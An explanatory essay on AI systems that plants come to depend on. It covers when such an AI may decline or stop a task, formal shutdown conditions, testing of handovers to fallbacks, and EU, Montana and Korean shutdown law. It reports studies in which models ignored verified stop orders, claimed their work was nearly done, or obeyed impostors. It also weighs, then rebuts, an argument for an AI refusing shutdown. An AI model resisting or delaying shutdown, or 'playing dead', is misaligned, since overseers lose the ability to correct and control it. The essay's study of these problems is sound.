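A timer on an aircraft has to start a landing or bring in another controller, not simply switch off the engines, and it has to go off well before the fuel runs out.

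A deadline limits how long a suspect AI stays in control, but not what it does in the meantime. If the suspected problem is a slow-developing software fault, five hours of restricted control is probably a reasonable risk. If there is good evidence that the AI is deliberately causing harm, five hours is too long, and the plant should remove it from control immediately and accept the burst pipes.

### Refusing before the task begins

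An AI can avoid much of this problem by declining a task while someone else can still do it. Medicine has a similar rule. Outside emergencies, doctors can usually decline a new patient, but they can't simply stop treating one they have already accepted. The American Medical Association's code of ethics requires a doctor who wants to withdraw to give the patient enough notice to find another doctor, and to help with the transfer when appropriate. Under the basic test, the notice has to be at least as long as the takeover time.

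Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should "ideally" raise concerns before it starts a task, because "incomplete actions can sometimes cause more harm than either completing or not starting them". It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand instead of stopping partway through. The passage is about tasks that Claude has doubts about, not specifically about controlling machinery, but the reasoning fits the column well.

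The doctor's duty comes from the patient's dependence on the doctor, while the constitution's advice comes from the harm that a half-finished task can do. An irreplaceable AI has both reasons to be careful about leaving. But a doctor gives notice so that the patient can find another doctor. If no one can replace the AI, notice helps only if someone uses the time to train a successor or make the process safe to stop.

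Some concerns arise only after the work has begun. A surgeon who finds an unexpected problem can stop the bleeding, close the wound and postpone the rest of the operation. The AI takes a similar course between finishing and abandoning its task when it drains the column. If a surgeon becomes unfit during an operation, the duty of care requires a safe end to the operation, but it doesn't require the surgeon to keep cutting. The same should hold for an AI with a fault.

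Under the constitution, refusing or staying passive is also always compatible with the absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons. Anthropic adds that refusal can conflict with Claude's other values and that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe. The second point matters more for a physical controller. A chatbot's refusal to write an essay changes little, but when the column's AI does nothing, the levels change while the valves stay where they are, so doing nothing is a poor default for it.

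The best time to refuse is just before the alternatives disappear. For an aircraft, that is before take-off, and for the column, it may be before the last operator able to run it goes home. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends considering the resources needed for a safe recovery, as well as those needed to finish, before accepting a task. A delivery drone should stay on the ground if it has enough battery to reach the customer but not to divert and land elsewhere if the garden is full of children.

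Refusing too readily also does harm, because people will start to ignore an AI that asks for help every evening. Suppose that keeping the operator at the plant overnight counts as a harm of 0.5 on the earlier scale. If the AI then has to leave during the night, having the operator there avoids the expected harm of 11 from preparing to stop without an operator. Asking the operator to stay is worthwhile if the chance of such a night is above 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 4.5%. The chance is probably higher than that when a blizzard is forecast and the AI has already restarted twice that afternoon.

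## Whether an irreplaceable AI should obey an order to stop

An AI that has accepted a task may later receive an order to stop partway through it. Suppose that during the blizzard, while the distillation column is hot and full, a manager at head office orders the AI to stop at once. The AI is still working, and it calculates that stopping would do serious damage. There is a simple argument that it should refuse:

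1. Stopping would cause grave harm.
2. The AI knows this better than the manager does.
3. The manager wants to avoid the harm.

If all of this is true, the AI seems to serve the manager best by carrying on, just as a taxi driver would ignore a passenger who shouted "Stop!" on a railway crossing. The argument applies even to an AI that only wants to help and has no wish to survive.

### Testing the premises

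How much harm stopping causes depends on what "stop" means. If the AI stops sending commands while the steam is on, hot liquid may escape, which rates 100 on the earlier scale. Cutting the steam first bursts the pipes (30), while draining the column first rates only 2. An abrupt stop would therefore cause grave harm but an orderly one would not, so the premise can't justify refusing both.

The AI also has to consider the harm of continuing, and the order to stop is evidence about that harm. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop is a credible sign that continuing could end very badly. The AI should therefore raise its estimate of that risk.

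Suppose that on 1% of nights the AI has a hidden fault that will let hot liquid escape if it carries on. The manager orders a stop on 90% of those nights and, by mistake, on 1% of the others. Once an order arrives, the probability of a fault is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%.

Before the order, the expected harm was 1 for carrying on and 30 for cutting the steam at once. After the order, the expected harm of carrying on rises to 48, so the AI should stop, even though none of its readings have changed.

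The result depends on how often the manager gives mistaken orders. If the rate is 5% instead of 1%, the probability of a fault is only 15%, and carrying on is again better than stopping. An AI that overestimates this rate by enough will therefore calculate that it should ignore its overseers.

It's also doubtful that the AI knows better than the manager. It has more readings from the column, but the manager may know that copies of the AI have failed at two other plants, or that an intruder has got into the control network. Neither fact would show up in the liquid levels. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) acknowledges that a person and an AI with the same aims can make different decisions if they hold different beliefs about the world, and that this undermines the guarantees in its own model.

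In the same model, an AI that treats its estimate of a person's wishes as certain never leaves a decision to someone who sometimes makes mistakes. A version with no measure of its own uncertainty did not do so in any of 1,000 simulated cases.

The manager probably wants to avoid the harm, but may still want the AI to stop, even if pipes burst, because they no longer trust it. If the order comes from an impostor who wants to damage the plant, it is wrong to assume that the person giving it wants to avoid harm. The AI then needs a way to check who is giving the order, which is a different problem from deciding when to disobey.

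### The only witness to its own necessity

Suppose the manager asks why the AI can't stop. The pressure forecast, the summary of the levels and the estimate of the damage all come from the AI. An AI with a stuck level sensor, or one whose training had taught it to protect its position, might give the same warning as an AI that was right. The manager can't tell them apart, so a rule that lets the AI refuse when it is right would also let the other two refuse.

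In the example, a justified refusal avoids a harm of 30, while a mistaken one adds 70 by raising the harm from 30 to 100. Refusing therefore reduces harm on average only if the AI is right more than 70% of the time when it refuses. After the manager's order, the chance that the AI has no fault is only 52%.

This threshold falls as the plant becomes more dependent on the AI. If stopping caused harm of 90 instead of 30, refusing would reduce harm on average even if the AI were right only slightly more than 10% of the time. The AI's case for staying therefore gets stronger whenever an operator leaves or the plant neglects a backup. An AI could win the argument honestly and with correct figures simply because the plant has no other way to run the column.

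### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) identifies this loophole and proposes a condition that closes it. In the paper's model, the AI first acts, and a person then decides whether to order a stop. The AI responds, and the system either shuts down or keeps running. The model separates the AI's response from the shutdown because an AI may try to stop and fail, for example if it has passed some of its work to other programs.

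Let *H* = 0 mean that the person orders a stop, and *S* = 0 that the system shuts down. *U* is the value of the outcome to the person, with zero as an acceptable level, and *U*ₛ₌₀ is what that value would be if the system shut down. E stands for the expected value. There are three conditions:

- **Obedience:** *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the person gives the order, the system is certain to shut down. The "do" means that this holds whatever led to the order, including in situations that nobody expected.
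- **Vigilance:** if E[*U* | *i*] < E[*U*ₛ₌₀ | *i*], then *H* = 0. Here *i* is the information the person has. If it suggests that stopping would be better than continuing, the person orders a stop. They may also order stops that aren't necessary.
- **Caution:** E[*U*ₛ₌₀] ≥ 0. On average, shutting the system down leaves the person at an acceptable level or better.

Although vigilance describes the person, the AI has to ensure it, for instance by not hiding information that would lead to an order.

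Together, the conditions guarantee that the AI does the person no harm on average, or E[*U*] ≥ 0. The vigilant person orders the AI to stop whenever continuing would be worse, and the obedient AI does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected value is therefore at least E[*U*ₛ₌₀], which the caution condition requires to be at least zero.

Vigilance is hard even with simple machines. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. People watching an AI have a harder task, because the danger may not be visible.

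### How an obedient AI can still trap its owner

Suppose the plant's position before it installed the AI is worth 0. Some years later, the AI has become expensive and spoils some of the product, so keeping it running is worth −5. Nobody can run the column without it, so stopping it is worth −50.

Vigilance requires a stop order only if leaving the AI running (−5) is worse than stopping it (−50). It isn't, so a manager who orders only necessary stops will never order one. The AI would obey a stop order, so obedience and vigilance both hold, yet the plant is worse off than if it had never installed the AI. The AI's performance could fall almost to −50 before vigilance required anyone to act.

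Caution excludes this situation because −50 is below zero. If the plant had kept enough capable operators to make stopping worth 0, the vigilant manager would compare −5 with 0 and order a stop. The AI would obey, and the plant would be back where it started.

Comparing a running AI with one switched off today doesn't reveal the problem. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to "non-obstruction", which roughly means that the AI leaves people at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if their aims change, as long as they remain vigilant. The trapped plant passes that test because −5 is better than −50.

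The table follows the column over eight years, with invented values.

| Time | Continuing | Stopping | Does vigilance require a stop order? | Does caution hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month, with able operators on every shift | +10 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Third year, with one able operator left | +8 | −20 | No | No |
| Eighth year, with none left | −5 | −50 | No | No |
| Eighth year, if the plant had kept its operators in practice | −5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

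The plant stops being cautious in the third year, when the AI is working well and nobody has a reason to complain. By the eighth year, the plant can get out of this situation only by training new operators while it tolerates the AI. On the night of the blizzard, nothing the AI does in response to the order can raise the value of stopping from −50 to 0. The plant therefore has to meet the condition before the AI becomes irreplaceable, and keep meeting it afterwards.

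Caution has two weaknesses as a practical test. First, it is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. If stopping is worth +3 on 95% of nights and −50 on the other 5%, the average is +0.35 and the condition holds, even though stopping on a night like this one is worth −50. Second, Carey and Everitt assume that *U* already reflects how much people dislike risk, which a plant's accounts may not. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, summarise the condition more strictly, as a requirement that shutting down is never harmful, which suits an irreplaceable controller better.

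Caution and vigilance also depend on what people value (*U*), which designers can't fully specify. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers knew *U* completely, they could simply build an AI to maximise it. For the column, engineers can instead use the basic test, which doesn't require a complete account of what people want.

### Giving the stop order absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues would rank obeying an order to stop above every task. They argue that a large finite bonus for obedience isn't enough. If obeying is worth 100 points and each task is worth 10, an AI with eleven tasks left scores more by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would make the AI useless, because every outcome that included the bonus would have the same infinite score, however well the AI did its tasks.

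Their solution is to give each outcome two scores, one for obedience and one for the task, and to compare task scores only when the obedience scores are equal. An AI with this ranking would never trade obedience for any number of completed tasks. It also wouldn't shut itself down without being asked, which is useful at the column.

But if the manager's order means "stop this instant", the AI would leave the steam on and let hot liquid escape, and no number of injuries would change its ranking. Benavoli and colleagues reply that people already know how to handle such consequences. A qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot shuts down, and a system without a human operator can go to a fail-safe state, so the surrounding infrastructure only has to manage the transition.

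That is a good answer for an aircraft with pilots, but no qualified pilot can take over from an irreplaceable AI, so the infrastructure has to provide a safe state or a working fallback. The column in the blizzard has neither. Absolute priority is therefore dangerous unless the system already meets the caution condition. Benavoli and colleagues also leave open how to build such a ranking into a real AI.

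### Obeying only in some circumstances

Thorstad defines the problem more narrowly, as creating an AI that shuts down on request in specified circumstances, doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise does its job well. He is concerned with AIs whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and doesn't discuss plants. At the column, the specified circumstances might exclude the few minutes when a half-open drain valve makes stopping especially dangerous.

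If the AI decides when an exception to a stop order applies, a faulty AI can wrongly exempt itself, and one trying to stay in control can hold a valve half open to keep the exception in force. The plant's operators can guard against this by writing and approving the exceptions in advance, limiting each to a few minutes, and using a separate position sensor on the valve to determine when one applies.

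Thorstad's other argument for a narrow definition is that making AIs easy to stop has drawbacks. His example is agents trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In a simple computer game, such an agent chooses at random between finishing early and pressing a button that gives it time to collect more coins, however many more it could collect. A controller with the same indifference might stop halfway through draining a column. Some ways of preventing resistance to shutdown could therefore make an irreplaceable controller less safe.

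### Obeying through an orderly shutdown

The AI could also accept the order at once but carry it out in a safe sequence. Carey and Everitt note that switching off an AI directly may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, for example, and that it should ideally return control responsibly. The EU's AI Act likewise refers to a halt "in a safe state", as Perez notes. At the column, the sequence might be:

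1. The AI acknowledges the order, closes the feed valve and stops all work except the shutdown.
2. It warns the manager that cutting the steam now would burst the pipes and that draining the column takes five hours.
3. The manager can still choose an immediate stop. Staff on site then cut the steam and disconnect the AI, without needing its cooperation.
4. Otherwise the AI drains the column, and the six-hour timer described earlier ends its control even if it hasn't finished.

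The worry is that an AI that puts its task first will also ask for more time. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted stop orders into software work that AI models were doing. On one set of tasks, 14% of the responses that failed to comply said the work was almost finished as the reason. One model confirmed that an order was genuine but still postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed repair.

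An AI that warns its operators about the effects of a shutdown can also go on to campaign against being shut down. Gunter and colleagues show that engineers can define shutdown as reaching a safe state within a fixed time, such as five minutes. They note that an agent can meet such a definition even if it resists for a time or improperly influences the decision to shut it down, as long as it stops in the end. Five hours would give the column's AI plenty of time to argue against stopping.

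The plant can address both worries with the safeguards described earlier: a deadline the AI can't extend and limits on what it can do in the meantime. The plant can also limit the AI to one warning.

Staff also need to check that the AI has actually shut down. Gunter and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that shuts down promptly in one setting will also do so in a very similar one. The proof fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks like shutdown but from which it can return. At the column, staff therefore have to confirm that the valves no longer respond to the AI, rather than rely on a screen that reads "stopped".

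An irreplaceable AI should warn people about the harm a stop would cause, then not interfere if they still order it. This position is the easiest to defend because it avoids most of the harm that makes disobedience tempting, and people keep the power to insist. The manager may still hear the warning and order an immediate stop when the AI is right that stopping will injure people. Obeying is worse than refusing in that case. But permission to refuse would also cover every AI that was equally sure of itself and wrong, and plants would have less control over their AIs the more they depended on them.

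### What models do when someone tells them to stop

AI models have resisted shutdown in contrived tests, but this is weak evidence about how an AI would behave at a plant. Thorstad points out that the most comprehensive study he found used a single kind of task and involved no significant harm. After the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance. In a follow-up, another team found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models.

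Biyani and colleagues tested a wider range of situations, running seven models through 63,000 tests on two standard sets of software tasks and on recorded sessions with real developers. The models had a tool for checking whether an order came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests on the three sets. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the tool had confirmed the order was genuine.

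The team also tried orders that the models could not check. In a separate test, it hid unauthorised stop requests in data that the models read while working. The table gives the results for one of the standard sets.

| Model | Didn't comply with a stop order it could check | Didn't comply with a stop order it couldn't check | Stopped on a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
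| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models couldn't check an order, those that usually obeyed the operator also tended to obey strangers. Fable 5 rarely stopped for a stranger, but it ignored almost a quarter of the real orders. When it could check them, it ignored none. Without a way to check, only DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both obeying the operator and refusing strangers.

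In most of the failures on the standard tasks, the model kept working and said nothing about the order. A plant that checks only for refusals would miss these failures, so its monitor should check whether the valves are still moving. The tests can't show how a model would weigh real injuries against an order, because stopping harmed nobody and the models didn't control any machinery.

### Stopping on a stranger's word

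According to the column, obeying a stop order from the wrong person can be as dangerous as refusing one from the right person. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts and computers and let twenty researchers try to make them fail. One agent had published several researchers' names without their consent. One of those researchers complained, rejected its offers to put things right and eventually demanded that it leave the chat server. The agent agreed and refused to respond to other users. It spent more than an hour promising to leave, until its owner told it to stay. In another test, an agent accepted a shutdown request from someone posing as its owner.

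These cases show that an agent can give up its work because someone with no authority over it complains. They are individual cases from a two-week experiment, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. If the AI running the column made the same mistake, a stranger's complaint could lead to burst pipes.

The AI therefore has to check remote orders, but it mustn't use the check as an excuse for delay. In the tests in the table, 39% of the responses that failed to comply called the order suspicious, but few of these used the tool that could have shown whether it was genuine. The column's AI could close the feed valve and reduce production while it checks. This does little harm if the order is false, and it means the shutdown is already under way if the order is genuine. If the check hasn't finished within two minutes, perhaps because the network is down, the person in charge on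 site decides. The switch in the control room needs no check, as long as only authorised staff can reach it.

### A constraint against dependence

Carlucci and colleagues turn the idea behind caution into an engineering requirement. Their analysis of AI coding agents lists as a hazard a deployment that creates dependencies which prevent a safe shutdown. The matching constraint is that no technical or operational dependency may prevent emergency shutdown, or a safe return to an earlier version, at any point during operation. A dependency that prevented shutdown on a single winter night would violate this constraint, even if shutdown were possible at all other times.

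The requirement applies before anything goes wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes it as hazardous when a person's well-being depends on a system that people no longer control, even if the system still works.

If the constraint has already failed and caused losses, Carlucci and colleagues call for isolating the AI by other means, such as cutting its network connection, and redesigning the deployment before returning the AI to service. At the column, cutting the connection would stop the AI but leave the hot liquid in place, so the plant would still need a safe shutdown.

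The plant would break the constraint on the day it lost its last operator who could run the column, unless its fallback and shutdown equipment could keep the column safe until a successor arrived. Managers could not detect this from the liquid levels, which would look the same as the day before. They therefore need to check, before each change that could make the plant more dependent on the AI, whether they could still stop it safely on the worst night of the winter. Such changes include a retirement, the removal of a backup or an update that gives the AI another valve to control. If they could no longer stop the AI safely, they should first train a replacement, repair the fallback or return the column to a mode that the remaining staff can run.

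## Showing that the handover works, and what the law requires

Managers who say they could stop their AI safely on the worst night of the winter should be able to prove it to an outsider such as a regulator or an insurer. A written plan proves little, because a plant can have complete plans even when its shutdown valves are frozen and its operators have forgotten how to run the column. An assessor should ask to watch a handover under conditions the plant didn't choose.

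### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see how a system responds. At the distillation column, engineers could hold a level reading at a normal value while the real level rises, cut the AI's connection while a valve is half closed, or arrange for the first operator on the call list not to answer. They should set the pass mark before the test. For example, the simple controllers might have to steady the column before the drift reaches 80%, when the plant must shut down.

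Some of these faults are too dangerous to cause on a hot, full column. Engineers can simulate them by connecting the plant's real control computers to a simulated column, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing. This tests the real switches and software but not the real valves, so the plant still needs some trials on the column itself, starting in its reduced mode.

The assessor should choose the date and the fault, and neither the crew nor the AI should know them in advance. If a drill is expected, the crew may have read the manual that morning, and the plant may have put its best operator on shift. The drills with the AI switched off, described earlier, are much weaker evidence if everyone knew they were coming.

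Shinde and colleagues add that a measure loses its value as evidence if developers also use it to train the system. An AI that has learned in a simulator to hand over within ten minutes will probably do so when tested there, even in situations that the simulator models incorrectly. The evidence should come from separate tests that don't share the simulator's assumptions.

### Measuring "transferability"

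ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, rates hazards partly by how easily a driver could avoid harm. A driverless car has no driver to rate, so in 2026 Shinde and colleagues proposed rating the car's own fallback instead. Their measure, "transferability", is how reliably the car completes the switch to a fallback before a deadline.

A success rate alone isn't enough, because it depends on where and how the tests took place. The proposal therefore calls for a full record of each demand on the fallback. The table gives example records for a driverless lorry and the column, with invented values.

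| What to record | Lorry | Column |
|---|---|---|
| Operating condition | Motorway, dry, daylight | Winter night, full production |
| Fault | The main computer stops | The AI stops sending commands |
| Situation at that moment | The shoulder is free | Drift is 20% of the way to the edge |
| Planned response | Pull over | Enter the holding mode |
| Deadline | 30 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Time to detect the fault | 0.3 seconds | 10 seconds |
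| Time until the fallback starts | 0.8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Time until it has finished | 15 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Where it ended | On the shoulder | Levels steady, simple controllers in charge |

The column's deadline is shorter than the 38 minutes given earlier because the drift has already begun.

From many such records, engineers work out the success rate and its confidence interval, then assign one of four classes:

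| Class | What the evidence shows | Where the vehicle typically stops |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The fallback consistently meets the deadline, with no loss of function | A minimal-risk location every time |
| T1 | It usually meets the deadline, with some loss of function | The shoulder or another safe harbour |
| T2 | It works only in some conditions | In its lane, under control |
| T3 | It often fails, misses the deadline or ends somewhere too dangerous | Nowhere acceptable |

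The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, not on the success rate. Twenty successes in twenty trials give a success rate of 100% but a 95% lower bound of only 86%.

The proposal isn't part of ISO 26262, and it includes no test results. It sets no universal pass marks, so each company would have to calibrate its own for each type of vehicle and condition, and one company's T1 might be another's T2. Three of its six authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck, although they write in a personal capacity. Still, the record would let an outsider check a company's claim to a rating such as T1.

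### A pull-over plan on a bridge with no shoulder

The most useful part of the proposal puts a number on the difference between the fallback a company designed and the one it can achieve in a particular place. Counting T0 as 0 and T3 as 3, the gap is

Δ*T* = *T*(achievable) − *T*(designed).

A positive gap means that the evidence falls short of the design.

Suppose the lorry is designed to pull over onto the shoulder after a computer fault, which makes it T1. Its fallback can drive safely for 30 seconds. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), braking at 2.5 metres per second squared takes the last 10 of those seconds and 125 metres. The lorry can therefore travel at most

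20 × 25 + 125 = 625 metres

from the fault to the place where it stops.

Its route includes a two-kilometre bridge with no shoulder. If the fault occurs in the first 1,375 metres, the lorry can't reach the far end in time and has to stop in its lane. The achievable class there is T2, so the gap is 1. Shinde and colleagues would then have the company qualify its claim, test further or keep the lorry off such roads. In thick fog, a lorry stopped there might be so likely to cause a crash that the class falls to T3. The gap would then be 2, and the claim would be invalid for that bridge in fog unless the company changed the design or the permitted conditions.

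Driving more slowly across the bridge doesn't solve the problem, because the lorry then travels less far in its 30 seconds. The fallback would need to drive for 85 seconds to reach the far end from anywhere on the bridge.

An overall success rate would hide the problem. Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 faults, spread evenly along a 40-kilometre route:

| Condition | Faults | Lorry reached the shoulder in time | Success rate |
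|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder available | 950 | 948 | 99.8% |
| On the bridge | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| Whole route | 1,000 | 964 | 96.4% |

The company could raise the last figure just by testing more on ordinary roads, so an assessor needs separate results for each condition. For the column, the conditions might include summer days, winter nights, full production and a crew one person short.

Even a well-controlled stop can end in a crash if other drivers don't expect it. Shinde and colleagues therefore propose a second rating, from P0 to P3, for how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. They combine the two as

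*C* = min(3, *T* + penalty),

where the penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A lorry that stops in its lane (T2) and gives following drivers unclear signals (P2) scores 3, the class for hazards that are difficult or impossible to control. The paper offers this formula only as an illustration, but it makes the point that a fallback has to work for the people around the machine too.

### What a run of successes proves

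Suppose each handover fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
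| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show a failure rate below 1%, a plant needs about 300 trials if none fail, about 470 if one fails, and about 630 if two fail. It also has to decide on the number of trials beforehand, because otherwise it could keep testing until the figures happened to look good.

These numbers apply to each condition separately. If a plant spreads 300 trials evenly over ten conditions, each gets 30, and the bound for each is 9.5%. A bound of 1% in every condition takes 3,000 trials.

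Computers can run that many trials in simulation, but people can't do that many drills. Two unannounced drills a year add up to 20 in a decade, so even a perfect record would leave open a failure rate as high as 14%. Engineers can test a valve and its controller thousands of times. This difference is a strong reason to let simple equipment keep a process safe for the first few hours, and to use people for what comes afterwards.

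The evidence also weakens as the system changes. If the AI's provider updates it every month, last year's trials involved a different AI, although tests of a separate fallback may still count.

The trials may not be independent either. Suppose a plant runs 300 trials on ten nights, 30 a night. All the trials on one night share the same weather, crew and equipment. A common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

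*n*ₑ = *n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of trials per night and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 trials are worth about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth ten, and the bound is 26%.

### Emergencies that tests miss

Suppose that on one night in 1,000 a storm blocks the roads, cuts the power and pushes the column into conditions the AI wasn't trained on, and that every handover fails on such a night. If a plant runs one trial on each of 300 randomly chosen nights, there is a 74% chance that none of those nights has such a storm. The plant would then report, correctly, that handovers fail on fewer than 1% of nights.

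But the AI may be more likely to have to leave during a storm. Suppose it has to leave on one ordinary night in 2,000 and on half of storm nights. Over 1,000 nights, one of them stormy, that averages about half a departure in ordinary weather and half a departure in storms. About half of all real handovers therefore happen in storms and fail.

Assessors should therefore choose trials according to what makes the AI leave. They can't test every combination of faults. Ten possible faults form 45 pairs, and testing each pair 300 times would take 13,500 trials. It makes more sense to start with faults that one event could cause together, such as a blocked road, a power cut and a frozen sensor. Shinde and colleagues likewise call for analysing single causes that could affect several safeguards. For the rarest failures, they say companies also need accelerated tests, statistical methods for rare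 events and an argument that their scenarios cover the important cases.

Testing one machine at a time misses emergencies that involve many machines. During the San Francisco blackout, the trouble came from hundreds of cars requesting help at once, which no number of trials with one car at a dark junction would have revealed.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that much of this uncertainty comes from the open world rather than from AI as such, because developers of any automated vehicle can't foresee every situation it will meet. Tests should therefore confirm or refute a case for safety that already rests on careful engineering, and companies have to keep checking their assumptions once the vehicles are on the road. In severe cases, they say, a company with a good safety culture grounds its fleet until it has solved the problem. A plant can't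 take an irreplaceable AI out of service in this way, so its operators have less room to learn from experience and need stronger evidence before they start.

### The EU AI Act

General AI laws require much less than this. The main European provision is Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable human overseers to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

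The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one, as Perez points out. The provision also concerns halting the AI system, not the process it controls. UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule discussed earlier, is far more specific, since it sets out how the car must slow down and stop if its driver never responds.

Article 15(4) makes backups optional. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers "may" achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, an explanatory passage that DATUREX's *Recital 75* reproduces, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its own operation safely. A system designed to switch itself off and leave nobody in control could therefore comply.

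Neither article binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for AI in listed areas, which include critical infrastructure;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

An AI system already in use by the relevant date is generally exempt from these duties unless its design later changes significantly. The systems that plants have relied on longest may therefore be the last to be covered.

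The same amendment may exclude some irreplaceable controllers altogether. Many systems count as high-risk only if they are a "safety component". According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this means a system intended by its provider to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not one intended solely for purposes such as automation or better performance. A provider could truthfully describe an AI like the column's as a way to save steam and labour. That description wouldn't reflect the plant's dependence on the AI, which develops later.

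Many robots fall under the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Society for Computers and Law's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the AI Act will no longer apply directly to products under that regulation. Instead, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Those requirements could specify what a balancing robot must do when it loses its main controller.

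Another part of the AI Act is written as if the user can manage without the AI. Perez explains that under Article 26(5), an organisation must suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. An operator of an irreplaceable AI would then have to choose between breaking the law and causing the harm of a sudden stop. The Act has no rule for resolving this conflict, so the operator needs a working fallback before the duty arises.

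### Montana's shutdown rule that didn't survive

In January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) proposed requiring operators of critical infrastructure to keep and test a way to run it without AI. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill as the *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The governor signed it on 16 April, according to the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

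| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from the AI | People must be able to take over within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Running without the AI | A fallback and a plan to continue operations and keep control | No requirement |
| Checking the arrangements | Test the policy and review it every year | No requirement |
| Written policy | A risk management policy that includes the fallback | A "reasonable" risk management policy, written after the AI is in use |

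MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening. The change is large, because a plant can now lose its last operator able to take over before it has written any policy. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. The Act covers only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", but it doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether setting a valve qualifies.

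The Act may also make stricter rules harder to introduce. It requires state and local restrictions on the use of computing to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as one such interest, but the final version mentions only a risk management policy. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, but a city that required a manual fallback might have to defend the rule in court.

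### Other American rules and proposals

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary risk management framework for AI that calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. Montana's Act refers to the framework only as guidance that a policy has to consider.

Two bills would go further, but neither is law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not enacted by early October, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous AI. According to Perez, the bill says the Secretary should consider requiring measures such as moving a dependent operation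 to a backup system or an earlier version. That is closer to a duty to prepare for a handover than anything now in federal AI law.

### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies, but not Montana's Act. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop an AI or a service that uses it. The one from California concerns licences for AI systems that can no longer label the content they generate. The two from China let regulators suspend online services. Only the laws of the EU, Korea and Vietnam provide for stopping an AI system while it is running.

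Korea's version shows how dependence can weaken such a power. The head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause not to. The operator of a plant that can't stop safely might argue, perhaps correctly, that it has good cause.

None of the forty specifies the order for stopping a system's parts, or who may allow it to restart and on what evidence.

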